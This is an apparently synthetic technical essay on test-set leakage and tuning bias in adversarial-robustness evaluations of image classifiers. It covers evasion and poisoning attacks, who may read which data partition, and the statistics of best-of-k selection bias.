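# Test-set leakage and tuning bias in evaluations of adversarial robustness

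## Data partitions and the attacks they are used to measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. A training procedure fits its rules to correctly labeled example pictures. Research on adversarial robustness measures how well a classifier works when someone deliberately alters the pictures it has to label or adds bad examples to its training data.

The reported percentages rely on an old machine learning convention in which researchers set aside some labelled data, make every choice without it, and score the finished system on it once. Test-set leakage occurs when information about this reserved data influences a choice that the score is meant to evaluate. Tuning bias is the error in a reported figure that results from choosing a setting based on its score on the same data used to compute that figure. Attacks make the convention harder to apply because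 both the attacker and the defender choose settings, and either could use the reserved data to do so.

### Training, validation and test sets

Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning depends on "one simple trick", splitting the data into one part for training and another for testing. Most experiments use three parts. Researchers fit models to the training set, choose between the fitted models on the validation set, and score the final choice once on the test set.

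For example, *Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on MNIST dataset*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library SecML, which implements attacks on classifiers, trains a small classifier to tell handwritten fives from nines. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of digit scans measuring 28 by 28 pixels. The classifier is a support vector machine, a method that places the boundary between two classes in the middle of the widest gap between them. The tutorial uses 100 images for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and the trained classifier labels 93.6% of the test images correctly.

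Training determines where the boundary lies, but some settings, called hyperparameters, are fixed outside training. One hyperparameter of a support vector machine is C, which controls how heavily the training procedure penalises mistakes on the training images. The tutorial simply sets C to 10. To tune C, a researcher would train one classifier for each of several values, score them all on the validation images, keep the best, and only then use the test images.

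The training images cannot do this job. A classifier that merely memorised its 100 training pictures would score 100% on them and guess on everything else. The validation score has a milder form of the same defect, which a little notation makes plain. Let $f$ be a classifier and $p$ its true accuracy, meaning the probability that it labels a fresh image correctly. Its score on $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ is

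$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose nobody consulted these images in settling on $f$. Then each term equals 1 with probability $p$, and the average of $\hat p$ over all the test sets one might have drawn is exactly $p$. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

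The argument requires $f$ to be independent of the images, and choosing $f$ by its score on them removes that independence. Each candidate's score is its true accuracy plus some luck in which images were drawn. Keeping the top scorer selects partly for luck, so the winner's score tends to exceed its true accuracy. That luck does not carry over to the test set, where the winner's score is on average its true accuracy. Raschka writes in the lecture slides *Model Evaluation 2* that test error is unbiased when "test sample and hypothesis" are "chosen independently", and adds that in practice it tends to be slightly pessimistic. The usual reason is the harmless one that practitioners often retrain the final model on all their data, so the score describes a model trained on less.

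An unbiased score can still be some way off. With $n$ test images, its typical distance from the truth is the standard error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 3.5 percentage points for 200 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many images. For the fives and nines, 93.6% on 500 images has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 91.5% to 95.7%. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, this interval requires at least 30 test examples, drawn independently of one another and of the model. If the examples are not independent of the model, the interval is centred on the wrong value, so a small standard error does not protect against tuning bias.

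### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Before measuring how a classifier performs under attack, experimenters need a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture.

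An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within set limits, at test time so that the model gets it wrong. Much of the security literature calls this an "evasion attack". The limit is usually a cap $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change, measured in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel; the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. In the digit tutorial, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may move an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 2.5. A change of that size, spread evenly, would alter each of the 784 pixels by about 0.09.

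Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search for such an alteration. Starting from the original image, it computes how changing each pixel would affect the model's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), then takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed region, the method moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. It then repeats the process. SecML runs a version of this attack on the first 25 test images. The classifier labelled all 25 correctly before the attack and 3 (12%) after it.

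Robust accuracy puts a number on this. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the share of data points that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed alteration. With $\Delta$ for the set of allowed alterations,

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

One successful alteration is enough to turn an image's term from 1 to 0. Robust error is one minus this quantity.

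Nobody can check every $\delta$. As Croce and colleagues note, computing the exact value is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. What researchers can do is run an attack $\mathcal{A}$ that returns one candidate alteration per image and count the images that survive. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for networks with one-bit weights, writes the result as accuracy on the attacked images,

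$$\mathrm{ACC}^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C(\mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon,p}(x_i))=y_i],$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $N$ the number of test images, and $p$ now stands for the choice of norm. An image that survives this attack might fall to a better one, so $\mathrm{ACC}^*$ can only equal or exceed $\mathrm{RA}$. It is an upper bound. The 12% on the digits is a bound of this kind, and the true robust accuracy on those 25 images is 12% or less.

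A reported robust accuracy thus contains two separate errors. The first is sampling noise from the finite number of test images, which can raise or lower the figure and is described by the standard error. The second comes from the weakness of the attack, which can only raise the figure, and testing more images does not reduce this error. Croce and colleagues point out that a badly chosen step size or too few iterations can be enough to make a model look more robust than it is.

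RobustBench, a public leaderboard, standardises the attack by scoring models with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. The leaderboard also accepts results from other attacks and shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. For the model that led in 2021, AutoAttack gave 66.58%, but the leaderboard listed 66.56% as the best known value because the model's developers had found that figure with an extra attack, a difference of two images in 10,000.

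The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the attacker gets the intended outcome. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks that work without access to a model's internals, relates this rate to robust accuracy. If a model has 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs, the success rate is one minus robust accuracy. Accuracy on the 25 unaltered digits is 100%, so 12% robust accuracy means an 88% success rate. Most models misclassify some unaltered inputs, and the success rate then depends on which images are counted in the denominator.

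For example, the strongest model on RobustBench's main leaderboard classifies CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten classes, under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. This limit lets the attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the model with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its robust error is therefore 24.7%, but this includes the 6.4% of images it misclassified before the attack. Among the images it had classified correctly, the attack broke only 19.6%. A paper could report either 24.7% or 19.6% as the attack's success rate. *ARBiBench* deals with this problem by dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, which gives 80.4% here.

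That model, like all 186 in Bunzel's comparison, gets its robustness from adversarial training. Each step of the training alters images to attack the current model, then updates the model on those images with their correct labels. This lowers accuracy on clean images. The leading model scores 93.6% on them, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. Adversarial training also adds choices, such as how strong to make the training attack and when to stop, each of which requires a validation set.

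### Poisoning attacks

Data poisoning attacks happen at training time rather than test time. The attacker adds or changes training examples to damage the model that somebody else will train on them. This is possible because few developers collect all their own data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and outside vendors as points of entry. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts the attacks by which test inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

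Indiscriminate poisoning, which Zhao and colleagues call "untargeted", aims to raise the error on all inputs. In the digit tutorial, adding 15 poison images to the 100 clean training images lowers test accuracy from 93.6% to 50.4%, which is close to chance for two classes of digit. Ordinary test accuracy, measured before and after poisoning, is enough to show the damage.

Targeted poisoning aims to make a model misclassify specific inputs that the attacker chose in advance. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier for dogs and parrots. The attacker wants the model to label one photograph of a black dog "parrot". Using a method called feature collision, the attacker alters a parrot picture until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the dog photograph, then adds the altered picture to the training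 data under its true label. The trained model still classifies almost every other picture correctly, so test accuracy reveals almost nothing about such an attack. Researchers instead count how often the model misclassifies the chosen inputs.

Backdoor poisoning targets any input that carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. SecML-Torch's *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for a related library, adds a white 4-by-4-pixel square to the bottom right corner of some MNIST training digits and relabels those digits as ones. A network trained on this data learns to associate the square with that label. To measure the effect, the tutorial stamps the square on 1,000 test images, and the network labels 43% of them "one". A stricter test would exclude the images that really are ones, roughly an eighth of the total, because even a network without a backdoor would label some of them "one" and score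 above zero.

Another experiment in the same tutorial shows that overall accuracy can hide the damage from a narrowly targeted attack. The poisoner swaps the labels on half of the zeros and half of the ones in the training data. The resulting network still labels 81.6% of the test digits correctly, but it gets only 3.5% of the zeros right and labels 89.4% of them as ones.

### Attacker, defender and evaluator

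An experiment with attacks has three interested parties, whereas an ordinary experiment has only one, the person who builds the model. The attacker crafts the altered images or poisoned training data. The defender trains the model and picks its safeguards. The evaluator draws the partitions, decides what each side may look at, and computes the score. In most papers one research team plays all three roles, which is difficult. Carlini and colleagues tell people who have just built a defence to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to break it. RobustBench partly separates the roles, because Croce and colleagues run the standard evaluation independently of the people who submit the models.

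The threat model specifies what each side knows. Cinà and colleagues describe the attacker by its knowledge of the clean training data, the model, and the test samples it wants the model to get wrong. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything, so the defence is tested against the worst case. They describe the defender by whether it has access to the training data (poisoned or not), control over the training procedure, access to the model's parameters, and a separate, clean validation set. Trusted data is a small set of examples that the defender assumes to be free of poison, and many defences cannot work without it.

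An ordinary developer uses a validation set to choose hyperparameters. A defender against poisoning may also use it as the trusted data, and an attacker can have a validation set too.

### What each part does in a poisoning experiment

SecML's tutorial *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models* illustrates the attacker's validation set with a very small example. It generates 300 random points in a plane, in two overlapping clouds, and the classifier has to predict which cloud each point belongs to. The plan is to split the points evenly.

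| Part | Who uses it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, 100 points | Defender and attacker | The defender fits the classifier to it; the attacker adds 20 poison points to it |
| Validation set, 100 points | Attacker | The attacker measures on it how much harm a candidate poison point does |
| Test set, 100 points | Evaluator | The evaluator scores the classifier on it before and after the attack |

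The attacker needs its own data because the harm done by a poison point shows only in the mistakes of a classifier trained on it. The attack program copies a random training point, gives it the wrong label, retrains the classifier with this point included, and measures the loss on the validation set. It then shifts the point in the direction that raises this loss and retrains again, a nested search known as bilevel optimisation. It makes all 20 poison points this way, one after another. Finally, it retrains the classifier on the training set plus the finished poison points and applies the classifier to the test points.

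The library keeps the two uses of held-out data apart. Its SecML reference page describes one input as "the attacker's validation data" and warns that the data for the final scoring is a different thing. The program itself, in Demontis and Biggio's *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.poisoning.c_attack_poisoning*, bears this out: the search for poison computes its loss on the validation data alone. (The tutorial's explanatory text swaps the names of the training and validation sets under its formula, which can confuse a reader who checks one against the other.)

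In the tutorial, accuracy on the 100 test points falls from 94% to 88%, but the split behind these figures seems to be wrong. The code first splits the 300 points into 200 for training and validation and 100 for testing. It should then divide the 200, but it passes all 300 points to the splitter again, with the same random seed. According to Melis, in *Source code for secml.data.splitter.c_train_test_split*, the splitter passes the sizes and seed straight to scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The copy of scikit-learn's code on the package host Gemfury shuffles the points in an order that the seed fixes and takes the held-out part from the front. Both splits use the same seed, the same 300 points and a held-out size of 100, so if the splitter works this way, the validation set and the test set are the same 100 points, and another 100 points go unused.

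This does not bias the 94%, because nobody used the clean classifier's score on those points to choose anything about it. The 88% was measured on the same points for which the program optimised the poison, so it probably overstates the damage the attack would do on fresh points. Finding out by how much would require a rerun with the second split drawn from the 200 points. The tutorial on fives and nines has no such overlap. Its attacker uses 500 images from MNIST's training file and the evaluator scores on 500 from the testing file, so the fall from 93.6% to 50.4% was measured on images the attack never used.

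## What counts as leakage when one side is an attacker

In an ordinary experiment, researchers should not use the test set until the end. Experiments with attacks cannot follow this rule strictly, because crafting an adversarial example requires the input that it alters. An attacker who wants a particular photograph misclassified, for example, must have that photograph. A usable rule has to distinguish this necessary access from tuning an attack on data that no real attacker would have.

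### A definition that starts from the claim

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They treat a reported rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand, which the threat model determines. If the threat model changes, the rate estimates something else. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison more meaningful.

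Their argument is about attacks on chatbots, but it also applies to test data. An indiscriminate poisoning score usually describes a situation in which someone plants bad examples, a company trains a model on them, and strangers then send the model inputs that neither the attacker nor the company has seen. The test set stands in for those future inputs, so an attacker who reads it has information that no attacker in that situation could have. A use of test data is therefore leakage when the party using it could not have that information in the situation the score is said to describe.

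Whether something counts as leakage depends on the paper's claim, so the same line of code can be leakage in one paper and legitimate in another. Authors can remove leakage by rewording the claim, for example to "accuracy on inputs the attacker had in advance", although readers may care less about that quantity.

### Which way the error runs

Suppose a defender is choosing among several defences. Write $a(d)$ for the accuracy of defence $d$ on fresh inputs and $\hat a(d)$ for its score on the test set. For any defence fixed in advance, $\hat a(d)$ equals $a(d)$ on average. The defender keeps the defence with the highest test score, $\hat d$, and reports that score. On every test set, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best defence. Averaging over all the test sets one might have drawn gives

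$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_d \hat a(d)\big] \;\ge\; \max_d a(d) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[a(\hat d)\big].$$

A defender who chooses the defence with the best test-set score will, on average, report higher robustness than that defence achieves on fresh inputs. The two averages are equal only if the truly best defence scores highest on every possible test set.

An attacker who chooses among sets of poison examples $P$ keeps the set $\hat P$ that gives the lowest test accuracy. With $a(P)$ for the accuracy of the poisoned model on fresh inputs, the inequalities turn round:

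$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_P \hat a(P)\big] \;\le\; \min_P a(P) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[a(\hat P)\big].$$

When an attacker chooses a poison set by its test score, robustness looks too low and the attack too strong. Suppose two poison sets would each cut accuracy on fresh inputs to 80%, but on one particular test set they happen to score 79% and 82%. The attacker reports 79%, whereas a defender choosing between two equally good defences with those same scores reports 82%.

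Leakage on the attacker's side helps a paper that proposes an attack and hurts one that proposes a defence. If one team tunes both sides on the test set, the two errors shift the result in opposite directions. They won't necessarily cancel, because the size of each depends on how many options the team tried on that side and how much their scores differ by chance.

### Why attacking each test input is not leakage

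An adversarial example seems to break the rule as badly as anything could. The attack reads the test image and its correct label, then searches, sometimes for thousands of steps, for the alteration that does the most damage to the score. To see why this is legitimate, compare the quantities that the two kinds of experiment estimate. With $f_P$ for the model trained on data containing the poison set $P$, they are

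$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf 1[f(x+\delta)=y]\Big]}_{\text{robust accuracy}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf 1[f_P(x)=y]\big]}_{\text{accuracy under the worst poisoning}}.$$

In robust accuracy, the minimum is inside the average because the attacker sees each input before choosing how to alter it. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker must commit to one poison set for all inputs before they arrive, so the minimum is outside the average.

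When an attacker perturbs each test image separately against a fixed model, the result for each image is 0 or 1 and depends on that image alone. The average over a test set is therefore an unbiased estimate, as it is for ordinary accuracy, and searching harder on one image has no effect on the others. But a poison set affects every test input at once, so an attacker who reads the test set can fit the poison to chance features of that sample.

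The same reasoning covers keeping the strongest of several attacks for each input, as AutoAttack does. If $\mathcal A_j(x)$ is the altered input that attack $j$ returns, then

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_j \mathbf 1[f(\mathcal A_j(x_i))=y_i]\;\le\;\min_j \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[f(\mathcal A_j(x_i))=y_i].$$

Suppose a model labels ten images correctly. One attack fools it on images 1 to 4, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, and together they leave 40%. The lower figure doesn't exaggerate the model's weakness, because each of the six images has an allowed alteration that fools the model, and anyone can check it. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results per input in this way. It also avoids the awkward finding that defence A is more robust to one attack and defence B to another.

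Even tuning an attack's step size on the test images cannot push the measured accuracy below the robust accuracy on those images, because every altered image still stays within the perturbation limits. On average, the robust accuracy on the test images equals the true robust accuracy. Tuning on the test images can, however, distort the estimate of how well the attack would do on new images at the chosen setting. That estimate matters little for assessing a defence, but anyone claiming that a new attack beats an old one by half a point needs it and should tune both attacks on validation images.

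The larger danger in these experiments is an attack that is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for this. For each test image, the researchers replaced the network's last layer with a small two-class classifier, trained so that some alteration within the allowed limits was certain to fool it. They then ran the defence's original evaluation on the modified network, where a strong enough attack must succeed. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Their procedure trains on test images, which would be leakage in an ordinary experiment, but is acceptable here because the score measures the attack's strength rather than the new classifier's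 accuracy.

### Hard cases

Some attackers look for a single perturbation that works on every input, such as a pattern they could print once and stick on anything. This resembles an adversarial example, but the attacker must choose the pattern before seeing the inputs, so the attacker's minimum is outside the average over inputs, as in poisoning. If the claim is about how often the pattern fools the model on new images, fitting it on the test images is leakage and makes it look too effective. The attacker should fit it on validation images. Accuracy measured with a pattern fitted on the test images is still a valid upper bound on ordinary robust accuracy, since each altered image is an allowed adversarial example.

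In targeted poisoning, by contrast, an attack can use a test image without leakage. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) makes barely visible changes to some training pictures of dogs so that a network trained from scratch will classify one particular bird as a dog. The picture of the bird comes from the CIFAR-10 test set, and every step of the search for poison uses it. This is not leakage because the attacker has chosen that bird as the target. Cinà and colleagues add that attacks designed for specific test samples should not be expected to work on others, even those of the same class.

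The score in such an experiment estimates how often the attack succeeds across targets and across the victim's training runs, so the attacker must not choose either based on the results. Huang and colleagues took the first ten birds in the test set, crafted poison for each, and trained six new networks per bird from different random seeds, for 60 outcomes in total. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on one common type of network. Had they chosen the birds after seeing which ones the attack could fool, the figure would have been biased, probably by a lot, because success varied widely between targets in a separate run on 20 airplanes. The 60 outcomes also carry less information than 60 independent trials would, because each group of six shares a bird.

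*Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) criticises earlier work for sometimes testing only one target or one network initialisation. Its benchmark averages results over 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen target, set of images to poison and starting network.

*MetaPoison* also includes an indiscriminate version of its attack. Because the goal is different, Huang and colleagues optimised this poison on different data, using random batches from a hold-out set. Error rose by only a few percentage points. To support a claim about fresh inputs, this rise has to be measured on images that were not used to optimise the poison.

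Some defences keep adjusting after deployment, for instance by recomputing a network's internal averages from the unlabelled images that come in. Whether this counts as leakage depends on timing. A spam filter that sorts a thousand messages overnight may adapt to all of them before classifying any. A system that must answer each request at once can learn only from earlier requests, so letting it adapt to the whole test set before its first prediction is leakage and overstates the defence's robustness. The defence must also receive the inputs as the attacker left them, without clean copies, and researchers must not use the test labels, even to choose how strongly the defence adapts. The attacker may know about the adaptation and try to steer it.

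Detectors, which refuse inputs that look tampered with, need a threshold for deciding what to reject. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of attacked inputs the detector catches and what share of clean inputs it wrongly rejects. Carlini and colleagues recommend such a curve for defences that reject inputs. Drawing it on test data leaks nothing because it involves no choice of threshold. Picking the most favourable point on the curve and reporting the detector's performance there is leakage by the defender, who in deployment would have no labelled sample of future attacks to choose the threshold from. The error is usually much smaller if the defender fixes the false-alarm rate in advance and reads off the detection rate at that point, but it is better to set the threshold on validation data and report both rates on the test set.

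A defender can also set a threshold by a rule that needs no labels. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had their defender discard the most suspicious 5% of training points in each class, regardless of the effect on the test score.

The last hard case is an attack's random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. An attacker with a copy of a deterministic model can try many seeds per input when searching for adversarial examples and submit only the alteration that works. Selecting seeds by result is therefore legitimate, and it brings the upper bound on robust accuracy closer to the true value. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starting points.

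Reporting the best of many tries stops being legitimate when the attacker gets only one. If the model's output is random and a single try succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 tries succeeds with probability $1-0.99^{392}\approx 98\%$. Chouldechova and colleagues use this calculation to show that a best-of-many rate and a single-try rate measure different things. An attacker who keeps the best try also needs a way to recognise it. In their experiments on chat models, selecting tries with a separate scoring model instead of the evaluator's own judge lowered the success rate only modestly.

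In indiscriminate poisoning, choosing the crafting seed by test accuracy is leakage of the kind derived above. Choosing the victim's training seed is illegitimate in every kind of poisoning, because the attacker usually has no control over it. Results from *MetaPoison* suggest that this second seed can matter more. Huang and colleagues crafted six sets of poison for the same bird from different seeds and trained 300 networks on each. The six distributions of results overlapped almost perfectly, but within each one only about half the networks misclassified the bird as intended. Picking the best crafting seed would therefore have gained very little, while picking the training run could have raised the success rate from about half to 100%.

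### The case for a well-informed attacker

Many researchers deliberately give the attacker more information than it would plausibly have. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, the attacker sees the clean training data, knows the training procedure and, unlike the defender, knows the test set in advance. One of their attacks tries different ways of dividing the poison between two classes and keeps the division that gives the highest test error. Koh and colleagues concede that a real attacker might lack some of this information, but argue that a defender should want to withstand an attacker who has it.

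The argument has a long history in security. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system, as with an encryption key. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), which studies attackers who tamper with a model before the victim trains it further, applies the principle to data. In one setting, the attacker has the victim's full training data, which gives an upper bound on the attack's performance. In the other, the attacker has only a substitute dataset from another domain. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) likewise uses perfect knowledge to estimate the worst case and considers limited knowledge more realistic.

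One objection to this is that the resulting figure no longer describes any real attacker. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) distinguish three levels of attacker. The strongest knows the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. The next lacks only the test data, and the weakest knows only the training data. They study the middle one because test data are often proprietary and the weakest attackers mostly fail against deep networks. They optimise its poison on a validation set.

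Schwarzschild and colleagues object more broadly to contrived conditions. When they trained the victim model on randomly flipped and cropped images, as most practitioners do, the success rates of two well-known targeted attacks fell to 51% and 19%.

Kerckhoffs' principle seems a poor fit for test data. It concerns facts about the system that an enemy might discover, such as the algorithm or the training set. A test set stands for future inputs, which the attacker in an indiscriminate attack cannot steal because they do not exist yet. A very well-informed attacker would know the distribution those inputs come from, and researchers can approximate that knowledge with a large validation set.

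Koh and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of an attacker who wants a "fake news" classifier to pass every page from a certain domain, and who would therefore know the relevant test inputs. The example is a good justification for targeted attacks, but it does not cover their experiments, in which the attacker tries to raise the average error on test data from the same distribution as the clean training data.

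Letting the attacker read the test set does not produce a true worst case either. Koh and colleagues note that nobody can solve the attacker's optimisation problem exactly, so their attacks approximate the solution. Leakage makes the damage look larger than it would be on fresh inputs, while the imperfect search makes it look smaller than the best attack could achieve, so the result is not a bound in either direction. With 3% poisoned data, their attacks raised the test error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%. They state openly that the attacker knows the test set, so the 24% figure fairly describes a filter facing a fixed batch of mail that the attacker had read beforehand. It becomes a leaky estimate when someone quotes it as the error to expect on next month's mail, and the difference between the two errors would have to be measured.

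### Who may read which partition

In their catalogue of about 45 poisoning attacks, Cinà and colleagues mark only targeted ones as needing the test samples. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge mainly concern the training data. A white-box attacker reads the real training set, while a black-box attacker typically collects a substitute and trains a stand-in model on it. Zhao and colleagues describe a grey-box attacker in between, who might have the pretrained model but not the data for its final round of training.

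The table assumes that the attacker and the defender use separate validation images. If they shared images, the defender would be tuning on the points the attacker had optimised against. Authors also need to state whether they assume the defender's validation data are free of poison. Koh and colleagues tuned their defender's regularisation on clean data and acknowledge in a footnote that a real defender would have only the poisoned mixture. In every row, the defender sees test inputs only as they arrive for prediction, without labels.

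| Kind of attack | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example for each input | Defender trains on it; a white-box attacker may read it | Defender tunes the model; attacker may try out settings | Attacker reads each input and its label while altering it |
| One perturbation for all inputs | Defender trains on it; a white-box attacker may read it | Defender tunes the model; attacker fits the perturbation | Attacker reads nothing before fixing the perturbation |
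| Indiscriminate poisoning | Defender gets the poisoned version; attacker reads the clean version or a substitute | Defender tunes the model; attacker measures the harm done by the poison | Attacker reads nothing |
| Targeted poisoning | Defender gets the poisoned version; attacker reads the clean version or a substitute | Defender tunes the model; attacker checks that ordinary accuracy holds up | Attacker reads its chosen targets and no other inputs |
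| Backdoor poisoning | Defender gets the poisoned version; attacker reads the clean version or a substitute | Defender tunes the model; attacker tries out the trigger | Attacker reads nothing until training is over, then adds the trigger to inputs |

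## How far selection on the test set can move a score

Choosing by test score makes a defence look more robust than it is and an attack look stronger than it is. How far the score moves depends on the number of test inputs, the number of candidates, how similar the candidates are, and whether the team saw earlier scores before building later candidates.

### Choosing the best of several models

Suppose a team trains $k$ equally good models, each with true accuracy $p$, and the models make their mistakes independently of one another. The accuracy can be ordinary or robust. On a large number $n$ of test inputs, each score roughly follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, centred on $p$:

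$$\hat a_j \approx p + \sigma Z_j.$$

Here $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ is the familiar standard error and the $Z_j$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. If the team reports the highest score, its average value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat a_j\big] \approx p + c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)\big].$$

The excess $c_k\sigma$ is entirely tuning bias, because every model's true accuracy is $p$. The multiplier $c_k$ is 0.56 for two models and 1.87 for 20. At $p = 0.5$, the highest-scoring of 20 models scores about 0.9 percentage points above its true accuracy on 10,000 test inputs, and about 6.6 points above it on 200.

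The multiplier grows very slowly: even 1,000 models only bring it to 3.24. To see why, take any $t > 0$. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The largest of $k$ positive terms is also at most their sum. Together these give

$$e^{t c_k} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_j Z_j}\big] \le \sum_{j=1}^k \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_j}\big] = k\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

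Taking logarithms and setting $t=\sqrt{2\ln k}$ gives $c_k \le \sqrt{2\ln k}$. Doubling the number of models barely raises this bound, but cutting the test set to a quarter of its size doubles the bias.

Real candidates are rarely equally good, and the differences between them can only reduce the bias. The winner's luck cannot exceed the greatest luck among the $k$ models, so if the standard errors are similar, selection inflates the winner's score by at most $c_k\sigma$ on average. If one model is better than the rest by several standard errors, it wins almost every time and its score has almost no bias.

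*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard guarantee that covers every score at once. If $k$ models are fixed before anyone looks at the test set, the probability that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, where $n$ is the number of test inputs. With 20 models and 10,000 inputs, all the scores are within about 1.8 points of their true values with at least 95% probability.

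Large test sets can support many such comparisons. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) sharpened this calculation for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes whose usual test set has 50,000 images. They found that a researcher could score 257,397 models with 75.6% accuracy and, with 95% probability, have every score fall within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

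### Why related models gain less

Most candidates in a tuning run share an architecture and a training set, so they tend to get the same images wrong. Let $d$ be the share of inputs on which exactly one of two models is correct. On each input, the difference between their results is $+1$, $-1$ or 0. If the models are equally accurate, this difference has mean 0 and variance $d$, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of

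$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

When two models disagree in correctness on 4% of 10,000 inputs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.2 percentage points. Two independent models with 50% accuracy would disagree on half the inputs, and the standard error would be 0.7 points. A researcher who has the results for each input can therefore detect much smaller differences than by comparing the models' separate error bars.

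The same calculation gives the best-of-$k$ bias for related models. Each score contains some luck that all the models share, because the test set happened to contain easy or hard images, and some luck of its own. Selection cannot exploit the shared part, which raises or lowers every candidate equally. If every pair of models disagrees on a share $d$ of inputs, each model's own luck has variance $d/(2n)$, and the expected excess of the winner is

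$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

For independent models $d = 2p(1-p)$, which recovers the earlier formula. The table gives the excess in percentage points.

| Models tried | Independent, 10,000 inputs | 4% disagreement, 10,000 inputs | Independent, 200 inputs | 4% disagreement, 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 2.5 |

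The independent columns assume 50% accuracy. The shared luck still affects every reported score, and with 10,000 inputs it can easily move a score by half a point, but this is ordinary sampling noise, not tuning bias.

Mania and colleagues compared the predictions of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. On 27.8% of the images, all 66 models were right, and on 4.7%, all 66 were wrong. When the researchers accounted for the similarity of each pair, the number of models that could safely be scored on the test set roughly quadrupled.

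They also ran an automated search over network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty designs chosen at random from the search averaged 96.8% accuracy. Pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images, but models this accurate would agree on about 94% even if their errors were independent. By the formula above, picking the best of 20 such models on 10,000 images adds about 0.2 points, compared with 0.3 if their errors were independent.

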